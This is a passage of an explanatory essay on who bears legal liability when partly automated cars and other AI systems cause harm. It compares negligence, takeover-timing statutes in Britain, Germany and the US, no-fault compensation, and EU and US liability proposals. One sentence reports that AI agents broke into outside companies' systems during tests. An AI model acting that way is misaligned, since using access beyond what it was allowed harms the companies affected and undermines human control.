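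Dana and McGee were both plainly careless, so a court could at least start by considering their fault. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) discusses accidents in which no user was careless. Selbst writes mainly about AI that advises people, such as medical and financial software, but he also includes partly automated cars. He argues that as decisions come to depend on AI, errors that more care could have prevented are replaced by "statistical certainties embedded within the technology", which are nobody's fault.

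He gives four reasons. Users often can't predict when an AI will be wrong, especially if its purpose is to find patterns that no human can see. Users also have limited attention and reflexes. Software exposes decisions to security flaws that did not affect them before. And an AI's errors may fall more heavily on some groups than others, which is hard to address by asking whether one person behaved reasonably.

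Suppose Dana had been watching the road the whole time and her car had suddenly swerved towards the man half a second before hitting him. No driver could have reacted in time, so she wasn't careless. Suppose also that the maker proves that its software crashes less often than people do and that no reasonable test would have revealed this fault. The man would then lose a negligence claim against either of them, and his remaining hope would be to prove that the car was defective.

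Selbst's first reason is much weaker for driving than for medicine. He treats the AI in self-driving cars as a special case that people can reliably oversee. He also warns against moving all responsibility to makers, because professionals could escape their duties of care "by buying a fancier computer" if product liability replaced negligence. He would rather keep users responsible for reasonable care and, at a minimum, have legislatures require AI that people can interpret.

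Tschider is more pessimistic, predicting that American tort law will let AI manufacturers operate "with almost no risk", partly because they can point to a human's error and partly because their contracts limit what customers can claim. The verdict against Tesla a year later makes her prediction look exaggerated for cars. It may be more accurate for software sold to businesses, where long chains of suppliers and licences separate the developer from the injured person.

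In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin would keep negligence but spell out what companies must do. Htin argues that courts have no clear idea of the burden (B) in the Hand formula when the precaution is human oversight. If a hospital buys software because it finds tumours that doctors can't see, the doctors may be unable to check its answers, which would make their burden effectively infinite. Htin would therefore define the burden by what companies can do, and proposes three duties.

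The first duty falls on deployers, who would have to give supervisors a job that people can do. They might, for example, make a judge write down her reasoning before she sees a risk score, show users when the software is outside the conditions it was trained on, or drill operators on how it fails. The second duty falls on developers. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Under the third, both would have to monitor the system after release and report serious failures to a central database, and the developer would have to fix known problems.

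The third duty fits the Tesla case best. A company that can update its cars over the air can respond cheaply to a problem it finds in its logs, for example by suspending drivers who keep ignoring warnings, as Tesla later did. The second duty would add little in cases like Dana's, because the log usually explains the crash well enough that the presumption would not arise. Under the second duty, a company might also satisfy a standard on paper and still leave an inattentive person as the only protection.

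### Employers and other deployers

McGee was driving his own car, but many supervisors work for someone. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, they could have recovered from Uber by proving that Vasquez was careless, without proving anything about the software. Uber might have argued that streaming a show was not part of her job, but an employee who does her job badly is usually still acting in the course of her work, and Vasquez was in Uber's car on Uber's route.

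In civil cases, then, the law already keeps an employed supervisor from bearing the whole cost. Criminal punishment doesn't pass to the employer in this way, so only Vasquez was convicted and given probation.

A deployer can also be liable for its own carelessness in hiring, training or supervising people. The plaintiff must generally show that the employer knew, or should have known, that the employee was likely to endanger others. Uber removed the second operator and failed to review the recordings, which would have been strong evidence of this.

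Vicarious liability depends on a careless employee. If an employer gives someone a monitoring job that no reasonable person could do for a whole shift, a jury may decide that the employee wasn't careless, and the vicarious liability claim fails. The injured person then has to argue that the company itself was careless to create such a job. They also have to argue that the company itself was careless if the person monitoring the system is an independent contractor, because companies are generally not vicariously liable for contractors.

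When the maker and the deployer are different companies, each has a reason to blame the other. Suppose Dana was driving for a courier firm that had switched off her car's warning chime because drivers complained about it. The firm made the decision, but the maker had provided the switch and could have expected some customers to use it. As *Bexiga* shows, a maker can't always leave safety to the buyer. Tschider points out that contracts along the supply chain often shift liability between companies. But those contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so the man with the van can still sue either the maker or the firm. If the car had injured Dana herself, workers' compensation would have paid her limited benefits and in most states barred her from suing her employer, leaving the maker as the obvious defendant.

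The people who would supervise an AI system may not expect the law to protect them. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed on a non-emergency trip. Twenty-one chose the crew on board, eight the system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department, although the questionnaire described an ambulance whose crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. The survey was very small and asked about operational responsibility, not legal liability. One respondent would refuse to turn the automation on if the blame for its crashes might fall on the driver.

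## The view that statute should fix when responsibility passes from machine to person

Supporters of a third view want a statute to fix in advance who is responsible at each moment of a journey, so that an insurer or an injured pedestrian could find most of the answer in the car's log. The ambulance worker in Himeji, who would refuse to use automated driving if a driver could be blamed for a crash, wanted to know the rule before setting off. Under negligence and product liability law, the answer comes years after the crash. George McGee crashed in 2019, and Tesla is still appealing the verdict.

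The most detailed American proposal comes from William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years. Britain and Germany have passed statutes that set different points at which responsibility passes from machine to person.

### The computer driver

*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a legal fiction called the "computer driver". *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), given to a congressional subcommittee, defines it as a computer with sustained control of a car's steering, and probably its speed. The software would owe other road users the same care as a human driver in the same situation. If it drove carelessly, the manufacturer would pay.

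A jury would compare what the car did with what an attentive, unimpaired person would have done. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) insists that the comparison be with a reasonable driver rather than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

The main attraction is lower legal costs. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light and does $8,000 of damage to another car. The experts needed to prove a defect in a product liability claim could cost many times the repair, while footage of the red light would be nearly enough for a negligence claim. Koopman wants to keep product liability as a last resort. On the Center for Auto Safety podcast episode *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, he and Widen also argued that the courts don't have enough judges, lawyers or experts to treat every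 such collision as a dispute about software.

The difficulty arose even in a large case, *Benavides*, where the plaintiffs' own expert couldn't explain why the emergency brakes hadn't engaged. A plaintiff suing over a computer driver's negligence would not need that explanation, because a careful driver who saw a stop sign and a parked Tahoe would have braked and the car didn't.

Carmakers sometimes argue that if their fleet crashes less often than human drivers do, they should not have to pay for each remaining crash as a bad driver would. Widen and Koopman reply that a person with a million clean miles is still liable for running a red light. If the cars are safer, their makers will face fewer claims and pay less for insurance.

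A human benchmark has a drawback when the machine detects more than a person could. Suppose a man in dark clothes stands in an unlit road, and a car's thermal camera detects him three seconds before any careful driver could have seen him. The car carries on and hits him. A careful human would have hit him too, so the computer driver may not have been negligent, even though the camera had supplied the information needed to avoid him. He would have to bring a design-defect claim, the slow and expensive route the proposal is meant to spare most victims.

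### Four modes and a ten-second rule

*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) replaces the six SAE levels with four modes of operation. A computer driver's duty would depend on which mode the car was in.

| Mode | What the car and the person do | Who is mainly responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The person steers, perhaps with cruise control or emergency braking | The person |
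| Supervisory | The car steers for sustained periods, and its safety depends on a person in some way | The maker, until responsibility passes to the person |
| Autonomous | The car needs nobody's attention | The maker |
| Testing | A trained operator watches software still under development | The maker |

In testing mode, Uber would have been responsible for Rafaela Vasquez's work as well as for the software. Supervisory mode combines Levels 2 and 3, because Koopman considers the division between them arbitrary. Some systems let a person watch a film until a bell rings, while others need someone watching the road every second, and he thinks the maker should manage the driver's attention to suit the system it has built. For example, a maker that expects a driver to spot a stopped fire engine with three seconds' warning should be tracking the driver's eyes.

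Responsibility would pass to the person mainly when the car issued a takeover request or when the person ignored a warning from the driver-monitoring system. Koopman told AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* that in either case the person would have a "10-second safe harbor" in which to regain control. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) supplies wording that a legislature could use. Under it, no court could find the person contributorily negligent or assign them comparative fault for the protected part of a handover. Contributory negligence is an injured person's own carelessness, so the rule would protect a driver who was hurt and sued the maker. The limit on comparative fault would also stop the maker from shifting blame to the driver when a bystander sued.

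Koopman's summary adds that the car must monitor its driver effectively, and that a person must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know they should. The second rule could conflict with the safe harbour. If a driver looks up two seconds after a request, sees a man in the road, and watches for eight more seconds without braking, the safe harbour would excuse her even though she breached the duty to intervene. A legislature would have to state which rule prevails, and excusing her would be hard to defend.

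### UN Regulation 157

The ten seconds come from UN Regulation 157, an international standard for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car by themselves on motorways. The original 2020 version limited them to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment allows speeds up to 130 km/h if the system can change lanes during an emergency stop.

Under the regulation, the system must check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and continues driving. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the system may begin a gentle stop with the hazard lights on, or sooner if the car or the system has failed severely. If a collision is imminent at any point, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

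*Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), a JURIST commentary by Widen and Koopman, describes the ten seconds as a grace period after which the driver is expected to take control. But the regulation governs what a car must be able to do before it goes on sale, so a court could still find that a driver who took eight seconds was careless, or that one who took twelve wasn't. Widen and Koopman ask whether liability should start only after the ten seconds, and note that no American state had adopted the standard.

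A carmaker's promise to take the blame doesn't settle the matter either. In March 2022 Mercedes-Benz executives told the magazine *Road & Track* that the company would accept legal responsibility while its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, was on. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* withdraws its earlier praise of Mercedes for the promise and credits Koopman with the correction. In Koopman's reading, Mercedes meant only that people could sue it for product defects, and the driver kept the duty of care even while watching a film.

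### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK Parliament dealt with criminal liability directly in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act lets the government authorise a car to drive itself if it is safe enough, and the safety standard must aim at least to match "careful and competent human drivers". 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the authorisation must state where and when the car can drive itself and how the person turns the feature on and off.

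The user-in-charge is anyone in the car who is in a position to control it but isn't controlling it while an authorised feature is on. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), specifies that this immunity covers signals and lights but not her condition or qualifications, so a prosecutor could still charge her with being drunk or having no licence.

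The car can issue a transition demand, which gives the user a set period to take control. The Act doesn't fix the length of that period, but each authorisation must require one long enough for her to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime. If she ignores the demand, her immunity ends when the period expires, and prosecutors can treat her as an ordinary driver. The car must also be able to deal safely with her failure to respond, for example by stopping.

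Two details protect her from a bad handover. Her immunity ends only if the car issued the demand "in accordance with authorisation requirements", so a demand issued later than those requirements allow shouldn't end it. If she takes over and then hits someone because of what the car had already done, she stays immune unless her driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the offence.

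Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* calls this entity primarily responsible for driving offences committed by the car. A regulator can fine the entity, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. The main criminal offences for companies concern false or missing safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured.

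No British driver can use the immunity yet. The sections creating it did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot taxi and bus services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

### Germany's duty to stay ready

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls while a highly automated system, roughly Level 3, is driving. But the person who switches on the system is still legally the driver and must stay alert enough to take over when necessary.

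The driver must take back control without undue delay when the system prompts her to, or when she realises, or obvious circumstances should make her realise, that the conditions for using the system no longer apply. A driver who is reading email needn't notice a faint lane marking, but she could be at fault if she kept reading while a snowstorm covered the windscreen. The British immunity has no such exception for dangers the user-in-charge should have noticed without a prompt.

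The Act also requires the system to give notice with "sufficient" time in reserve but does not specify how many seconds that is. To help courts reconstruct what happened, the car must record the time and place whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a fault occurs.

Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*, describe German liability as centred on the driver and the keeper, who is usually the owner. The keeper owes compensation even without fault. The driver is presumed to be at fault but can avoid liability by proving that she wasn't. The injured person therefore has a claim whether or not the handover was reasonable. The timing of the handover mostly affects the driver's liability and any claim the keeper's insurer later makes against the manufacturer.

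Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating Driving Automation in the European Union*, point out that the EU was working on AI regulation and civil compensation but had no parallel initiative on criminal responsibility.

### American statutes

Congress has not passed a liability statute for self-driving cars. According to *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, an overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the federal regulator collects crash reports and investigates but leaves fault to the courts and the states. Representative Robert Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 in February of that year, and it has cleared a subcommittee. In 2023, Koopman asked Congress to declare that manufacturers owe other road users a duty of care and to let the states apply their own law from there.

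California's Assembly Bill 1777 lets police cite the manufacturer when a car driving itself commits a traffic violation. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Robots Under Arrest* welcomes this change as a model for other states.

Since 2019, Utah law has held that a Level 3 system that has issued a takeover request remains responsible for obeying traffic law until it disengages. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), effective 6 May 2026, leave that rule in place but don't specify who pays when the "responsible" party is software. Widen and Koopman avoid this gap by naming the manufacturer as the responsible party.

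For Levels 4 and 5, the Utah bill does nearly the opposite of what they propose. It bars ordinary negligence claims against manufacturers and developers for crashes that happen while the system is driving, and it treats a claim of careless design or testing as a product liability claim. It also rules out punitive damages. In exchange, injured people get a simpler route to compensation, up to a limit. Someone whose loss exceeds that limit would still have to produce the technical proof that Koopman wants to spare people after everyday crashes. Most of the new liability rules expire in July 2030.

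### A takeover request four seconds before impact

Suppose Dana is watching a film in her Level 3 car, as the system allows, while it drives along a motorway at 60 km/h. A man is changing a wheel behind a van that has broken down in her lane. The car issues a takeover request 67 metres from the man, four seconds before impact, but does not slow down. Dana needs six seconds to look up from the film, understand the scene and reach the brake, so the car hits the man two seconds before she is ready.

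She would have had to brake hard within about 2.8 seconds to save him. The car had much more time. Even braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but ordinary, it needed only 35 metres to stop.

Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, the computer driver owed the man a duty of care because the car was steering. Only four of Dana's ten seconds had passed, so a court couldn't assign her any fault for responding slowly. The jury would then ask whether a careful driver who knew about the van 67 metres ahead would have continued at 60 km/h. A careful driver clearly wouldn't have, so the maker would pay. If the van had instead swerved in front of the car too late for anyone to stop, neither Dana nor the computer driver would have been negligent.

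In Britain, once the relevant sections are in force, the result for Dana will depend on how long her car's authorisation gives her to take over. If it gave her ten seconds, she would still be immune from driving offences at the moment of impact. A maker could not easily remove that immunity by choosing three seconds, because the period must be long enough for a person to prepare and take over. The regulator would also ask why the car had not braked. The man would claim against the insurer under an earlier statute.

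A German court would need to examine Dana's conduct more closely, because she was still the driver and the law did not guarantee her a set number of seconds to respond. Six seconds was probably not an undue delay for someone legally allowed to watch a film, especially if the car had given too little notice, but she would have to rebut the presumption of fault. If the broken-down van had been visible for half a kilometre with a warning triangle behind it, the man's lawyers might argue that obvious circumstances should have alerted her. That argument is weak, because a Level 3 car should be able to handle a stationary van, and she was entitled to look away.

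The results change if the request comes 12 seconds before impact and Dana does nothing for 14 seconds. Under the proposal, responsibility passes to her after ten seconds, two seconds before the crash. If her car's transition period was ten seconds, she would lose her British immunity at the same point. A German court would very likely call 14 seconds an undue delay. But the maker shouldn't escape liability in any of the three systems, because a car that can drive itself should have slowed down when nobody answered. A rule that moved the whole loss to Dana after ten seconds would excuse the maker for that failure.

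### Late requests, early requests and silence

If the law draws the line badly, a maker can control which side of it a crash falls on. If responsibility passed as soon as the system asked a person to take over, software could hand over a hopeless situation just before impact and leave the person responsible. Utah's rule ties responsibility to disengagement, which creates a similar risk if the system can disengage by itself, as Autopilot did just before McGee's crash. A late shutdown can have sound technical reasons, as Koopman acknowledges, but it leaves the person little time to act. He wants manufacturers to collect data on any crash in which a computer driver was active during the last 30 seconds, so that switching off wouldn't keep a crash out of the records.

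A ten-second safe harbour mostly removes the maker's incentive to issue a request late. It also commits the maker to handling sudden dangers, because a car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and a hazard may appear much closer. This seems a reasonable obligation for a maker that tells customers they can look away.

The safe harbour also gives makers an incentive, though a smaller one, to request a takeover too early. A maker could program its software to issue a request whenever there was slight uncertainty, because responsibility would pass to the driver ten seconds later if the driver ignored the request. Drivers who received many needless requests would start ignoring them. A regulator that approves each system, as in Britain, can refuse one that issues too many requests. An American state that adopted the ten-second rule without an approval process would lack this check.

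Ten seconds may also be too short for some people. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* warns that someone who has mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to understand what is happening on the road, so the right number of seconds depends partly on how quickly people regain their attention. In the JURIST commentary, Widen and Koopman raise the related problem of a car that hands over control too late for any reasonable driver to recover. The British rule on offences caused by the car's earlier driving deals with this problem better than any fixed number could.

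Critics of new legislation think courts can manage without it. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* observes that dozens of states have authorised automated driving and accepted existing liability rules as adequate for now. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Robertson (2024) argues that product liability law already allows courts to divide responsibility between driver and manufacturer, partly because manufacturers have worked so hard to win drivers' trust. The verdict in *Benavides* a year later supports her, but the plaintiffs needed several experts and six years to get it, which few people with smaller claims could manage.

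The British and German rules would not have helped Dana in her original case. Her old car was a Level 2 model and never asked her to take over. In Britain it would have no authorisation, so she would have no immunity, and in Germany she would have no right to look away. A statute that protects only the users of Level 3 cars leaves the driver of a Level 2 car responsible throughout, however much of the driving the car does. It may also encourage makers to stay at Level 2, and Greenberg Traurig reports that some have retreated from Level 3 because of the liability risk. Britain's Act does, however, make it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to convince people that it can drive itself.

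Widen and Koopman's proposal would change the outcome because it initially assigns the duty of care to whoever or whatever is steering. Dana's old car was steering and never transferred the duty back to her. It had predicted the collision 50 metres away, where a careful human would have braked. The maker could blame Dana only by showing that she had ignored a monitoring warning or should have realised that she had to intervene. The car had given her no warning, so the dispute would be over whether a driver who looks down for her glasses should know that she might be needed.

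The same reasoning would have made the dispute over McGee's accelerator less important, since Autopilot was steering whether or not his foot was on the pedal. He received no new audible warning in the last minute, and Autopilot shut down far less than ten seconds before the crash, so Tesla might have owed most or all of the loss instead of a third. That would be hard to justify when the driver was speeding in the dark and had got around the lockout many times, unless the duty to intervene were strong enough to make him liable too. Widen and Koopman's rule would make responsibility for many ordinary crashes simpler to decide, but in cases like McGee's a jury would still have to decide what the driver should have known.

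## The view that victims should be paid first, whoever was at fault

A jury can divide the fault correctly and still leave the injured person without most of the compensation they are owed. Suppose the man with the van survives Dana's crash but needs care for the rest of his life, and his loss is $10 million. The jury finds him blameless and puts 67 per cent of the fault on Dana and 33 per cent on the maker, the split the Florida jury chose for George McGee and Tesla. Dana has $100,000 of insurance and no other assets.

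| Rule | Dana's insurer pays | The maker pays | The man receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $0.1 million | $3.3 million | $3.4 million |
| Joint and several liability | $0.1 million | $9.9 million | $10 million |
| California's mixed rule, if $6 million of the loss is economic | $0.1 million | $7.3 million | $7.4 million |

Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share, so the man bears the $6.6 million that Dana can't pay. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the whole sum from either Dana or the maker. If the maker pays, it may claim $6.6 million back from Dana, but the claim is worthless. California makes wrongdoers jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and only severally liable for pain and suffering.

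Florida now applies several liability in most cases, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*. Under the state's earlier rule, a defendant could owe far more than its share of the fault. In 1987 the Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Walt Disney World pay 86 per cent of a woman's damages from a crash on a driving ride, although the jury had put only 1 per cent of the fault on Disney and 85 per cent on her fiancé, who had rammed her car.

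On this view, a company that bears 1 per cent of the fault can be charged for 86 per cent of the loss, though that seems harsh, because the percentages measure how badly each party behaved, not how much of the injury each caused. If a chime would have prevented Dana's crash, she and the maker each caused the whole $10 million loss. Any part she can't pay must fall on either the maker, which was partly at fault, or the injured man, who was blameless.

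Much of the shortfall comes from Dana's small insurance policy. Britain requires drivers to carry unlimited cover for injuries to other people, and EU law requires more than €1 million per victim, but many American states require only about $25,000. A state could help the man a good deal by raising that minimum, without passing any law about automation, though every driver would pay more for insurance.

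Joint liability also doesn't help the victim if the jury clears the maker. He then gets $100,000, however badly he is hurt. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want someone with money to pay him before anyone decides who was at fault.

### Who should pay first

Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, argue that the law should name one party in advance and make it pay in all circumstances. That party should be whoever is best placed to reduce the risk and insure against it. In their view, liability exists mainly to compensate victims, and safety regulation is a better way than liability to make cars safe.

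The vehicle's keeper could be the one to pay, and several European countries already have some version of this rule. In Germany the keeper owes compensation without fault, as described in the last section. Italy makes the owner liable alongside the driver. Under a French law of 1985, the *loi Badinter*, a victim can claim if a motor vehicle was involved in the accident, and the driver can't avoid liability by blaming the victim's ordinary carelessness. These rules apply to every car, automated or not, so they cover Dana's Level 2 car.

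German law caps a keeper's liability at €5 million for an ordinary crash and €10 million if a highly automated system was driving. The legislature introduced the higher cap in 2017, as Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues note in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*. The man could recover more than the cap by proving that Dana was careless, which would be easy.

Naming a first payer helps victims only if that payer has money or insurance. According to Roussou and colleagues, Shenzhen makes the driver of a Level 3 or 4 car pay when the vehicle was at fault. A victim there depends on what the driver's insurance covers.

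A no-fault fund avoids that problem by collecting money in advance. New Zealand has run one for all accidental injuries since 1974. It covers people hit by any car and largely bars them from suing for compensation. But such funds usually pay by a fixed scale, so the man would probably receive his treatment and part of his lost wages rather than a jury's $10 million. The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have proposed a fund, paid for by manufacturers, for people injured by highly automated cars, which would exclude Level 2 cars.

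| Regime | Who pays first | What the man must show | Does it reach Dana's Level 2 car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The maker | A defect that caused his injury | Yes |
| German keeper liability | The keeper's insurer | That the operation of the car injured him | Yes, up to a limit |
| Britain's 2018 Act | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | No |
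| New Zealand's fund | The fund | An accidental injury | Yes |
| Abraham and Rabin's fund | The fund | An injury from a highly automated car | No |

### Britain's insurer-first rule

British motor insurance has traditionally paid what a negligent driver owes. When a car drives itself, the person inside may have done nothing wrong, in which case her insurer would owe nothing. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* closes this gap. Its part on liability came into force in April 2021, and the tort scholar Goudkamp calls the Act by far the most significant British development on civil liability for automated vehicles.

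Section 2, *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*, makes the insurer liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer must also pay for the insured person's own injuries, which ordinary third-party cover does not do. If Dana were hurt while watching a film in her Level 3 car, she and the man could both claim. Some public bodies don't have to insure their vehicles, and they pay as owners instead.

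The insurer can reduce what it pays if the victim was partly to blame. It can also limit its cover for an insured person who altered the software without permission or skipped an update she knew was critical to safety. After paying, it can recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the maker.

This arrangement spares the victim most of the dispute over the handover. Suppose Dana grabs the wheel one second before impact, and the parties disagree about whether she or the car was driving. Her insurer pays under the ordinary rules if she was driving carelessly, and under the Act if the car was driving itself. The man could lose out only if she had taken over and driven carefully, and the car's earlier driving somehow did not count as the cause.

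The Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able, at least sometimes, to drive themselves safely. Its explanatory notes describe these as cars that can drive without human oversight, which excludes Level 2. In Dana's original crash, the exclusion would hardly matter to the man, because she was plainly careless and her British policy would cover his injuries without limit. It would matter in a Level 2 crash where the driver had been watching and the car swerved too late for her to react, because the man would then have to prove a defect.

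### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and replaces a 1985 directive. It settles a long dispute by expressly counting software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud.

The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect and a third party's act together caused the harm. Dana is the third party here, so if the car was defective, its maker would owe the man the full $10 million and could then seek a contribution from her under national law. If a European court had found Tesla's car defective and valued the losses as the Florida jury did, Tesla would have owed the full $129.1 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, though the directive does not provide for punitive damages. The 1985 directive contained the same rule, so the makers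 of defective cars have borne the risk that a driver cannot pay under European law for decades.

A driver who sues over her own injuries is in a weaker position, because the court may reduce her award if she was partly at fault. The directive also excludes some losses. For example, the man can't claim for damage to his van if he uses it only for work.

He must still prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but the directive makes this easier. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the maker must hand over relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For Dana's car, that would surely include the log and might include records from the rest of the fleet. The court presumes that the car was defective if the maker refuses, if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction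 caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.

The presumption about malfunctions would not help the man much, since Dana's car did what its designers had intended. He might do better with another rule for technically complex cases, which requires the court to presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it. That rule could have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, whose expert couldn't tell why the emergency brakes had failed to engage. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

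In Dana's case, the two sides would argue about what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the instructions, which told Dana to watch the road, and the reasonably foreseeable use of the car, which includes drivers who look away. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. That last factor fits a claim about emergency braking much better than one about automated steering. The man and the maker would therefore still have to go through most of the argument about relying on inattentive people.

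The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Cars on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, so the old rules will govern most European crashes for years. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, which rules out many crashes involving older cars.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted theirs by the summer of 2026, when Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The delay matters to victims because they generally can't rely on a directive to sue a private party until the country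 has put it into national law, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national versions also differ on one defence. By default, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Germany and most other countries with published bills keep this defence, while Finland's draft omits it. The defence would help the maker of Dana's car little, because its own software had predicted the collision.

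### The AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive mostly concerns companies that make or supply products. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system carelessly remains subject to its country's ordinary negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one, such as when a system didn't sound an alarm it should have.

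But the proposal would have done little for many people harmed by systems that defer to a human. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI only gave information or advice and a human then decided what to do, on the theory that the harm could be traced to the human in the ordinary way. The proposal would therefore not have helped a patient whose doctor dismissed a correct warning from an AI.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. AI agents have since broken into outside companies' systems during tests, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability legislation. The European Parliament debated the question in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers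 are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was already a full rulebook. But the Act doesn't ensure that victims are paid, because it lets regulators fine companies without requiring anyone to compensate an injured person.

### Bills in the US Congress

The main American proposal on AI and product liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists four grounds for suing: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A courier firm that had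 disabled Dana's warning chime might therefore be liable, unless a court decided that using a switch the maker had supplied was not a substantial modification.

The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would give the man a new way to sue, but he would still have to prove his claim before being paid. The bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, although it had gained cosponsors in March. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

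Newer proposals mostly respond to chatbots and AI agents rather than cars. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a draft in October, would help non-customers harmed by an AI system sue its developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That month Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senate negotiators have also discussed a general duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so its effect on victims would depend partly on which state protections it removed.

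### Is it fair to charge a company that was careful?

Suppose the maker of Dana's car had tested it thoroughly and fitted every sensible precaution, and the car still hit the man. Under the fullest form of strict liability, the maker would have to pay even if nobody proved a defect. The law professor David Vladeck gave four reasons for such a rule for driverless cars, which Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) quote in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*. He argued that people hurt through no fault of their own deserve redress, and that the car's creators can absorb the cost or spread it through prices. He also argued that the rule would avoid the expense of litigating fault that may be impossible to establish, and that companies may innovate more under a predictable rule than an uncertain one.

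The cost-spreading argument is strong. A $10 million loss ruins one person, but spread across 200,000 cars it adds only $50 to the price of each. However, this argument and the one about redress support a public fund or compulsory insurance equally well, so neither explains why a careful maker in particular should pay.

*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that people owe one another human attention. A driver sees a man in the road, understands from context what he might do next, and adjusts. Someone who hands this work to a machine gives up the ability to care for the man in that way, which wrongs him even if the machine is efficient and safe. On this account, strict liability compensates for that wrong.

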